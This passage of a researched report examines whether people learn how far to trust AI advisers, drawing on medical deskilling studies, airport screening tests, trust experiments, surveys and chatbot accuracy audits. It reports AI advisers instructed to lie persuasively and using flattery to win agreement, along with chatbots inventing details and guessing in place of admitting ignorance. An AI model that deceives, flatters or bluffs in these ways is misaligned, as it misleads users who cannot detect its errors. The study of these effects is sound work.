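| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors' final figure was higher mostly because those who had found polyps most often at the start performed a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase.

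Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did worse without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since AI had not helped them.

The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a fair amount of damage to doctors' skills. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also lasted long enough that practice could have offset some loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), which found that doctors' detection rates without AI held up after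 AI arrived.

AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Routine use of AI may weaken some doctors' unaided skill, but the evidence so far is too mixed to say how often this happens or how long it lasts.

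If checkers do lose skill, both earlier results get worse. If Ruth's checks come to catch only 50% of errors instead of 80%, checking stops being worthwhile at a reliability of 95% rather than 97%, so she gives it up sooner. The figure of 790 answers holds only if she recognises every mistake she looks at. If she recognises only half of them, she needs about 1,600 answers.

Giving people the task back from time to time is one way to maintain both their skill and their attention. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that psychologists have good evidence that this reduces complacency, and describes a computer model that reproduces the effect. The drawback is that people do some of the work the machine was supposed to save them.

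### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security staff have an especially hard job of this kind, because they can spend a whole career examining X-rays of luggage without seeing a bomb. People are bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* on volunteers who searched cluttered, luggage-like pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

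Many airports therefore use software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see a threat. They get a message if the weapon was a test image, and a different message if they miss a test image.

The images give screeners feedback that real luggage almost never provides, and let an airport measure how well its staff are doing. By the same calculation as before, an airport needs about 110 test images to find out whether a screener's detection rate has slipped from 80% to 70%, which it could never learn from real bombs.

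It is much less certain whether the images help screeners find more real weapons, because a missed weapon usually leaves no record. Threats remain rare even with the test images, and Wolfe's results suggest that people will still miss many of them. Staff may also come to recognise pictures that the software often reuses. In 2015 a leak revealed that undercover testers had carried mock explosives and banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports had used test images for years. Some of those failures happened when staff searched passengers' bodies, which the images don't improve, and nobody knows how the screeners would have done without the images.

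An office could use the same method on staff who check an AI adviser's work. Suppose a law firm has a chatbot summarise contracts, and a manager plants 50 mistakes in the summaries before staff review them. If the reviewers find 40 of the 50, they catch about 80% of mistakes. The firm can use that rate to estimate how many mistakes the chatbot made itself. If the reviewers also find 8 mistakes that the manager did not plant, the chatbot probably made about 10. By repeating the exercise, the firm could track the chatbot's reliability over time.

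If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the chatbot's own, the firm will overrate its reviewers and underestimate how often the chatbot is wrong. The firm also has to remove any planted mistakes its reviewers miss before a client relies on them. A person who uses a chatbot alone cannot use this method, because they would know where they had put the mistakes.

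## Experiments on whether people learn how far to trust an AI adviser

A researcher can plant mistakes in a chatbot's advice without telling the person who receives it. The researcher then knows exactly how reliable the chatbot is, and can test whether people come to trust an accurate chatbot more than an inaccurate one. Researchers could not do this with clergy or doctors, because nobody assigned families at random to good and bad ones.

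In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a less accurate human forecaster, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm rather than a person. Later researchers concluded that both happen, depending on the task and on what people have seen the algorithm do. Dietvorst's participants turned against the program mainly after seeing its errors, while Logg's mostly received advice without learning how accurate it was.

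### Five conversations

The most direct evidence about chatbots comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They ran four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analysis methods.

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight of water while in the canoe but only its own volume once it sinks. Only 19% of a test group got this right. In the first two experiments, participants averaged 49% on the 30 questions, no better than chance.

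Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer, true or false, as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Each conversation lasted up to five minutes, and the participant then answered the question again. Participants in the feedback groups learned the correct answer before going on.

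The fifth conversation was the test. The adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
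| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

The levels differ between experiments partly because the final questions differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about. In Experiment 3, it was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so following the adviser meant giving up an answer they knew.

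### What feedback changed

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who got it. Among participants who got feedback, 67% switched if the adviser had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. By a rough calculation, that 46-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points.

Without feedback, 48% of people followed the adviser that had always been wrong, and 38% followed the one that had always been right. Chance could easily produce this difference, because the margin of error is around 20 points with about 50 people in each group. The data are compatible with a small advantage for the accurate adviser, but not with one anywhere near 46 points. Experiment 2 had also found no clear advantage for the accurate adviser, with 90% following it and 89% following the inaccurate one.

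The 67% who switched on the fifth question, when the adviser lied, all gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, but they had good reason to. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each participant had confidently got two right and two wrong. Participants with feedback had therefore seen the adviser be right all four times and their own confident answers be right only twice, and their trust followed that record.

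Participants without feedback noticed some of the bad advice. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of those with the always-right adviser switched to its answer, compared with 53% of those with the always-wrong adviser. So nearly half of the second group rejected false advice on questions they felt sure about. But they followed the adviser just as readily on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

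The adviser's record affected what people said about it more than what they did. In Experiment 1, participants with the always-wrong adviser rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six earlier studies, only one of which had deliberately exposed people to an AI system's errors and then measured their behaviour. In that study, too, reliance fell less than reported trust. A questionnaire that shows trust falling after a scandal may therefore exaggerate how much people's behaviour has changed.

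### A high starting point

Participants relied heavily on the adviser from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more if it did well. In Experiment 4, which used the newer GPT-5, 83% switched to the AI's answer the first time it disagreed with them. After four conversations in which it had been right, 90% did, but the increase was not statistically significant. A fairer comparison allows for the AI having argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. In that comparison, a good record raised reliance from 74% to 90%. A poor record had a larger effect, lowering reliance to 55% for an adviser that had been right half the time.

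Sensible learning would produce some of this lopsidedness. Suppose a participant starts with experience equal to ten chatbot answers, eight of them right, and so expects 80% accuracy. Four more right answers would raise that estimate by 6 points, to 86% (12 out of 14), while four wrong ones would lower it by 23 points, to 57% (8 out of 14).

The same arithmetic makes the 61% in Experiment 1 look more reasonable. A participant whose own answer is no better than a coin toss should still follow an adviser they expect to be right 57% of the time. But after four failures, someone with no earlier experience of chatbots should have expected the adviser to be right only about 17% of the time, and kept their own answer. So whether these participants were too trusting depends on how much they could infer about this chatbot from their earlier experience with others.

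Experiment 4 also compared the AI with human advisers, who were other participants. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. When the adviser first disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%. People were probably right to prefer the AI, because the human advisers were strangers who had found the same questions difficult, while Jones and colleagues note that the AI models could answer the questions correctly when not told to mislead. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI recognised it as one.

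A good record hardly helped the human advisers. Their success rate was 51% if they had always been right and 45% if they had been right half the time. This may be because they often argued badly for the right answer. When they had to defend a true answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote, for example, that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". When such an adviser turned out to be right, participants may have put it down to luck.

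### How far these results reach

The finding about missing feedback comes only from psychology students at one American university, whose average age was 21. Experiment 4 included adults of all ages, recruited online, but everyone in it who received advice also got feedback. None of the participants earned anything for correct answers, and people might resist bad advice more firmly if it could cost them money. Each participant had five short conversations in one sitting, while a regular user of ChatGPT has hundreds over several months.

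The advisers were also unlike ordinary chatbots because the researchers had told them to win the participant's trust and allowed them to lie. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may defend it less skilfully, or back down when the user objects. On the other hand, hardly any real chatbot is wrong every time, so real users have to tell, say, 95% accuracy from 85%, which is much harder than telling 100% from 0%.

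The design also removed a clue that people often have, because the adviser agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, whatever its record. Outside the laboratory, users who know a subject and work out their own answers disagree more often with an adviser that has got worse, which warns them, as the first section described. These participants had no such warning, and nor do people who are right only half the time. The experiments therefore show how little people learn without feedback when they know little about the subject.

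### How finely people learn from outcomes

Feedback helped Jones's participants tell a perfect adviser from a hopeless one. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback also helps people detect smaller differences between advisers. In one experiment, 150 people saw a computer's forecast of the chance of rain, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and then learned whether it had rained. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans and then learned whether the borrower had repaid. Participants in both experiments completed 20 rounds and rated their trust in the system after each one.

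The researchers showed different groups different versions of the forecasts. One version was overconfident, with stated probabilities that were off by about 9 percentage points on average in the rain task. Another had been corrected so that its probabilities were off by less than 1 point. Participants trusted the two equally, but they gave lower ratings to a version in which the outcomes were unrelated to the forecasts.

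Participants can hardly learn more than this from 20 rounds. If a forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on each of 20 days, an average of 18 will be wet if the forecaster is right, and 16 if the true chance is 80%. Like Ruth with her 20 spot checks, a participant could not reliably tell a two-day difference from luck.

People also infer more from a single error than its frequency justifies. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI system that sorted 14 images into harmful and harmless. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as harmful. The mistake was either mild or severe, and came at the beginning,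 the end or a random point.

All of these participants saw a system that was right 13 times out of 14. Their average trust on a five-point scale was 2.72 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a mild one did. One participant said the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

Caring about severity when deciding whether to use a system is reasonable, because a serious error does more harm. Giving so much weight to the last image is harder to justify, because one error after 13 correct answers is weak evidence that a system has become worse. The effects were modest. Comparisons between individual groups were significant only in the military scenario, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant once Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no error. If the effect of timing is real, a company could make its product seem more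 trustworthy by ending a demonstration on a run of easy cases.

People must also decide whose performance they have just seen. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser did not notice that the student had chosen an invalid course. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

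Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. They did not trust the AI assistant more for catching the mistake. One catch is little evidence of reliability, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain in trust. But the result suggests that when AI works behind a professional, clients mainly judge the professional, so their opinion of the AI may not follow its performance. The assistant was always right when it stepped in, so the experiment cannot show whom people would have blamed if it had been wrong.

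### Practice without answers

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) found no improvement in people's judgements of how far to trust an AI system as they saw more cases without being told the correct diagnoses. The researchers showed 418 people in Britain, chosen to resemble the population, the system's assessments of 15 photographs of moles and other skin lesions. Each assessment gave the probability of melanoma, the system's rating of how reliable that figure was, and the parts of the image that had influenced the result. Participants then rated their trust in the assessment and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

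Participants' average trust was 70 out of 100, close to the system's actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Ventura and colleagues doubt that participants had worked out the system's accuracy, and think the match may be a coincidence. If so, participants' trust was right on average without good reason, like Paul's in the first section.

The researchers also compared several ways of introducing the system. One group learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's assessment of the same lesion. This group's trust averaged 73, compared with 67 for people who received the least information, perhaps because the warned group took the frankness as a sign of honesty. But the warning itself may have had no effect, because the warned group had also seen examples that the least-informed group had not, and its trust did not differ significantly from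 that of a group that saw similar examples without the warning.

Ventura and colleagues put more weight on which photographs people happened to see. Each person saw one of five sets, and the set explained on average about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's accuracy. Much of this follows from the system being more accurate on some sets than others. If everybody rated their trust at 70, a person whose set the system got 70% right would be exactly on target, and one whose set it got 50% right would be 20 points out. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which leaves just a little room for people to have picked up on the quality of the assessments.

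Longer experience might do more, but there is little evidence. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff on a German campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. The survey included four increasingly difficult mathematical problems, which respondents answered correctly 95%, 81%, 67% and 48% of the time. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right.

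That is a large gap for people with so much practice, but the study is too small to establish it. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, not all of them the same people. The first three success rates are consistent with a group of 21 and the last with a group of 23, so they may describe different respondents. With 23 people, 48% means 11 correct answers. The study also had no comparison group without AI, and hard problems tend to make people overconfident even without it.

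### Confidence, wording and flattery

People who don't learn whether an answer was right can still judge the answer itself. Some can spot a false argument, but this depends on how sure they were beforehand. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when the AI argued against a right answer, people who were 50% confident in it gave it up about 82% of the time, and people who were 90% confident gave it up about 60% of the time. Confidence was a poor guide, though, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowing more about a subject resisted no better than others, but people who enjoy thinking hard resisted a little better.

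Showing an adviser's confidence in each answer could help users decide how far to trust it. Language models often have an internal measure of confidence, such as the probability they assign to an answer, but users see only the wording. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, readers estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

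Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with an AI system's answers to medical questions, and made their own final answers more accurate. Users don't get this help from an adviser that sounds equally sure whether it is 95% or 60% likely to be right. But hedging works only if the adviser does it when its answers are less likely to be right, because people would soon learn to ignore an "I'm not sure" that came with every answer.

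Numbers express confidence more clearly than words but do not necessarily improve decisions. Nizri and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which displaying a confidence score helped people trust a system more on the cases it was likely to get right, without improving the decisions that people and system made together. In other experiments, a system's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than the confidence it expressed. Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting probabilities to offset how people misread them. If people treat a 90% chance as 80%, the system shows 90% when its actual estimate is 80%. Participants' decisions then followed the forecasts more closely, though their stated trust did not change. But anyone who takes the numbers literally, or checks the forecasts against outcomes, will find the system overconfident.

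Flattery was associated with persuasion in experiments by Jones and colleagues, even though it carries no information about accuracy. They used an AI model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations and checked a sample of the labels by hand. When the AI disagreed with a participant, the odds that it persuaded them were 1.8 times as high if it had flattered them, after allowing for its other tactics. For example, a 70% success rate without flattery would correspond to about 81% with it.

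Flattery may not have caused the difference, since an adviser has more reason to compliment someone who is already starting to agree. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's first message and controlled for what the participant had written before it. Flattery still predicted success, with odds about 2.5 times as high. A proper test would have told some advisers to flatter and others not to, but the researchers did not run one. GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

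### What everyday use can teach

People adjusted their reliance when they learned the right answer soon after the advice, when that answer made clear who had been wrong, and when the advisers differed greatly. Some everyday uses of AI come close to these conditions. For example, a chatbot's program either runs or crashes. Many others do not. Pension advice may take decades to prove right or wrong, and a job application could be rejected for many reasons. Jones and colleagues also point out that people mostly ask about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes.

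Everyday feedback is also lopsided. A user who discovers a mistake counts it against the adviser, but a mistake they never discover counts as a success. If the adviser is right with probability r, and the user discovers a share d of its mistakes, the reliability that the user sees is

1 − d × (1 − r).

If an AI adviser is right 80% of the time and the user notices half of its errors, it appears to be right 90% of the time. If its accuracy then falls to 60%, it appears to be right 80% of the time. The user's trust falls, but only by half as much as it should, and it is too high throughout.

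The distortion is worse when the user compares different kinds of question, because mistakes are easier to discover on some than on others. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of question | Answers that are right | Mistakes the user discovers | Reliability the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes | 90% | 9 in 10 | 91% |
| Employment law | 75% | 1 in 5 | 95% |

This user has learned from experience to trust the adviser more on employment law than on cooking, although it is wrong two and a half times as often on employment law. If its actual reliability on employment law fell from 75% to 65%, the reliability the user observes would fall from 95% to 93%.

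## What surveys show about use, trust and accuracy

The experiments suggest that people learn how far to trust an AI adviser only when they get feedback, which everyday use often doesn't provide. Polls about AI now go back far enough to show how use has grown, and they provide some evidence about trust. It is harder to tell whether use or trust follows accuracy, because pollsters and the people who test chatbots seldom work together.

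### How fast use has grown

The Pew Research Center found that 33% of US adults had used a chatbot by summer 2024. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% used chatbots in February 2026 and about a quarter of adults used one every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the earlier survey, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, while the 2026 figure counts people who say they use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would count in the earlier figure but probably not in the later one, so the change in wording may hide some of the growth.

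More Americans read AI summaries in search engines (60%) than use chatbots. Another 10% are not sure whether they have read one. Many of these readers probably have what Luhmann called confidence rather than trust.

Use has grown even faster in some other countries. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford University, has surveyed Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States three times. The latest round, by Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026), in *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, took place in August and September 2026 and added three more countries. In the original six, the averages were:

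| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use an AI system such as ChatGPT every week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use one every day | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Use ChatGPT every week | | 22% | 34% |
| Used AI in the past week to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used AI in the past week to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Few users say they chose AI because it is accurate. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary of the latest survey round, reports that 64% named faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and 56% liked being able to ask in ordinary language. Only 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources did. Wikipedia's early readers probably had similar reasons for using it.

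### Answers, companies and society

A person can, without contradiction, expect a chatbot's answers to be right, distrust the company that makes it, and think AI will be bad for the country. A headline about "trust in AI" may refer to any of these opinions, but only the first can be compared with the chatbot's accuracy.

The polling company Morning Consult tracks trust in AI brands daily in more than 40 countries. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) defines trusting a brand as expecting it to "do the right thing", which is closer to Gallup's question about the honesty of the clergy than to a question about whether an AI's answers are correct.

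Americans have a low opinion of AI companies. About six in ten told Pew that they were not confident US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. They are also gloomy about society, with 40% expecting AI to affect it badly over the next 20 years and 16% expecting it to do good. If using chatbots made people optimistic about AI, young adults should be the most hopeful, but they are the most pessimistic:

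| Age | Use chatbots | Expect a bad effect on society | Expect a good effect on society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |

Part of this pattern comes from older people answering "not sure" more often. It also does not hold for every group, since 70% of Asian Americans use chatbots and slightly more of them expect a good effect than a bad one. But the table is a reason not to treat a poll about the future of AI as a poll about its answers. ChatGPT's skill at explaining statistics may lead a student both to use it every day and to dread the job market.

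The Collective Intelligence Project, which organises public consultations on AI, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds in 2025. In *How the World Lives with AI*, it reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots and only about 34% trusted AI companies. People can hold both views, as they do when they trust a bank's cash machines but not its managers. However, the company decides what the chatbot's next version will be like, so someone who distrusts the company has some reason to doubt that the answers will stay good.

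In at least one round, the project asked whether people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, and Collective Intelligence Project researchers reported that 50% did. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that about 12 percentage points fewer people trusted faith and community leaders. More people trusted family doctors and public research institutions than chatbots. The question was about acting in people's interest, which is different from being right.

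Fewer people, between 37% and 38%, thought that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. This may reflect their view of politicians more than their view of AI, and people who think AI could decide better do not necessarily want it to. In the nine countries of the Reuters Institute's latest survey, only 14% had used an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, for a real task in the past week. Many of the others may not have had one available.

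Small differences in wording can change what a survey finding means. The project's index for 2025 reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* instead gives 58% as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. Someone who distrusts both, but distrusts politicians more, would count only towards the first figure.

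The project's participants also seem to be unusually keen on AI. The project reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month, while only one in ten Americans told Pew they use chatbots for this at all. The countries and questions differed, but a gap that large suggests the project reaches many more heavy users than a typical national poll does. A round of about 1,000 people in 70 countries averages only about 15 per country. The project's finding that people trust chatbots more than the companies behind them is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the same people answered both questions.

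### Why users trust chatbots more than other people do

People who use AI advisers trust them much more than non-users do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, found that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. The share was 44% among users and 17% among non-users. For comparison, 37% of people said they trusted most news most of the time.

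It is tempting to conclude that using a chatbot raises trust by 27 percentage points. But the same figures would appear if using a chatbot had no effect at all. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 trust chatbots for news and 800 do not, and suppose that nobody ever changes their mind. People who trust chatbots are naturally readier to use them:

| | People | Share who use chatbots | Users | Non-users |
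| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust chatbots | 200 | 22% | 44 | 156 |
| Do not trust them | 800 | 7% | 56 | 744 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |

In the example, 44% of the 100 users and 17% of the 900 non-users trust chatbots. These match the Reuters Institute's figures, even though nobody in the example learned anything from experience.

There is some evidence that people do select themselves in this way. Many of the Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that doubts about accuracy were a major reason, though more cited lack of interest and worries about privacy. The Reuters Institute also leans towards the view that trust leads to use. It found that chatbots are more popular for news in countries where people trust them more, and that the link between trust and use is weaker for social media. It suggests this is because people still have to choose to get news from a chatbot,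 while they come across news on social media whether they trust it or not.

This can be true even if Simon is right that trust is not the main reason people use AI. Someone may need to think a chatbot reasonably accurate before using it, but use it because it is quick. The 21% in Simon's summary said AI was more reliable than the alternatives, but a user can trust an answer without believing that.

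Some users may also have left after bad experiences. Suppose 150 people try a chatbot for news and 50 stop because it misleads them. A later poll would count those 50 as non-users and find the remaining 100 users fairly satisfied. The gap in trust between users and non-users would then come partly from people whose trust fell when the chatbot performed badly, as calibrated trust requires. The gap is therefore consistent with experience raising trust, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

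Asking the same people again after a year would help distinguish these explanations. Repeated polls of different people could also help if use grows enough. For example, suppose the share of people who use chatbots for news rises from 10% to 50%. If use itself produced the whole gap in trust between users and non-users, overall trust would rise from 20% to about 30%. If the gap came only from who chooses to use chatbots, overall trust would stay at 20%. Trust among users would then have to fall to 40% or less, because out of every 1,000 people, 500 would be users and only 200 would be trusting.

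Evidence from Norway hints that trust in AI does not automatically rise with use. Forskning.no's *Nordmenn bruker KI mer, men tilliten er fortsatt lav* (July 2026) reported on a study by Norway's Institute for Social Research, which found that Norwegians were using AI more while their trust remained low. More of them also feared its consequences for democracy, power and critical thinking. But those fears are about society, and could grow even if people found AI's answers better every year.

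How much users say they trust AI depends heavily on the question. In the Digital News Report, 44% of users trusted news from chatbots, but in the survey by Simon and colleagues a few months later, 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers. The surveys covered different countries, but the wording probably also matters. People asked about answers they have received think of their own experience, while people asked about news from chatbots in general may think of what they have read about made-up stories. Perlis encountered something similar in patients who disliked doctors but liked their own.

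Trust was also about the same for other uses. Of the people who used AI for factual questions, 75% trusted its answers, as did 76% of those who used it for advice. AI is unlikely to be equally reliable at naming a capital city and at advising someone whether to leave a job. The figures come from overlapping groups who asked different things, so they cannot prove that individual users fail to adjust their trust to AI's reliability. But they show no sign that people trust AI less where its mistakes are hardest to discover, as with advice.

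Simon and colleagues gave respondents true-or-false questions about how AI works. Among people equally aware of AI products, those who scored higher used and trusted AI slightly less, apparently because they knew more about its limitations. Their caution is reasonable, but general knowledge of AI's limitations does not tell a user how often a particular chatbot is right about, say, train times. A user who has read that chatbots make things up may still be judging them by the models of 2023.

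### Programmers trusted AI less as it improved

Programmers are better placed than most people to judge AI's answers, since faulty code often crashes. Every year Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys tens of thousands of them. From 2023 to 2025 it asked how far they trusted the accuracy of AI tools:

| Stack Overflow survey | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
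| Use AI tools or plan to | 70% | 76% | 84% |
| Trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust their accuracy | 27% | 31% | 46% |

AI became far better at programming in those years. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software, the best models solved about 2% of the problems in late 2023. By May 2025 they solved more than 70% of a version from which human reviewers had removed unfair problems. Trust therefore fell as reliability improved, at least as this test measures reliability.

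The programmers may still have been responding to what they saw, because better tools encourage people to attempt harder tasks. Here is an invented programmer who at first asked AI only for short pieces of code, and two years later asks for whole features half of the time:

| | Right on short pieces | Right on whole features | Right on what this programmer asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 90% | 20% | 90% |
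| 2025 | 95% | 60% | 78% |

The AI has improved at both tasks, yet more of its answers now disappoint this programmer. In the 2025 survey, the most common complaint, shared by two-thirds of respondents, was about solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". One would expect this complaint about tools that can attempt a large job but cannot always finish it.

Other explanations are possible. Early trust may have been too high and fallen as people gained experience, or the later surveys may have included more sceptics whose employers made them use AI. Different people chose to take part each year. The figures do rule out the idea that people will inevitably trust AI more as they use it more.

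### Comparing trust with accuracy

If trust followed accuracy, people would trust more accurate products more. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people about individual products in June and July 2025. At almost the same time, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how well four AI assistants answered news questions.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit in which journalists put the same set of questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists judged around 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. The assistants almost never declined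 to answer.

Setting the two studies side by side gives this picture:

| | Trust it | Distrust it | Trust it, among people who do one or the other | Answers with a significant problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 17% | 63% | 36% |
| Gemini | 18% | 11% | 62% | 76% |
| Copilot | 12% | 7% | 63% | 37% |
| Meta AI | 12% | 16% | 43% | not tested |

Far more people say they trust ChatGPT than its rivals, mainly because more people know it. Among people with a definite opinion, the balance of trust and distrust was almost the same for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, although the journalists found significant problems in twice as many of Gemini's answers. Meta AI was the exception, perhaps because people were thinking of its owner, the company behind Facebook. On this evidence, the public did not distinguish Gemini, the assistant with the most problems, from the others.

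That is less damning than it looks, because most of Gemini's problems concerned its sources, and a user who asks who won an election may not care whether the link is correct. Few people used AI for news, so most had little chance to notice these problems. The broadcasters had a reason to find fault, since chatbots compete with them for an audience. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, and its share of answers with significant problems had since fallen from 51% to 37%.

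Companies have since replaced all of these models. In autumn 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published results on how often newer models guess when they do not know a fact. The firm gave models difficult factual questions to answer from memory. Among the questions each model failed to answer correctly, it measured the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. That share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

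These figures are not error rates. If k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly and g is its rate of guessing on the rest, then the share of its answers that are right, leaving out the questions it declines, is

k / (k + (1 − k) × g).

Suppose two models can each correctly answer half of a set of hard questions. Per hundred questions, a model with a guessing rate of 59% gives 50 right answers and about 30 wrong ones, so 63% of its answers are right. A model with a rate of 4% gives only 2 wrong answers, so 96% of its answers are right. A user should trust the second model's answers far more, even though both models give the same number of right answers. The difference almost disappears on easy questions. If both models can correctly answer 98% of the questions, about 99% of the first model's answers are right, compared with nearly 100% of the second's.

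ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used it and about a quarter used Gemini. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that guessed more in Artificial Analysis's test, but this does not show that the public has picked the less reliable adviser. Chatbots can look up missing information on the web, which the test does not allow, and people with free accounts may get a different model from the one tested. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out in November, after the year's main surveys, so their respondents cannot have had it in mind.

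Google's Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' 2025 audit, but a year later a Gemini model had a very low rate of guessing in the other test. This may reflect a real improvement, or only that the first test measured how well models cite news sources and the second how well they recall facts.

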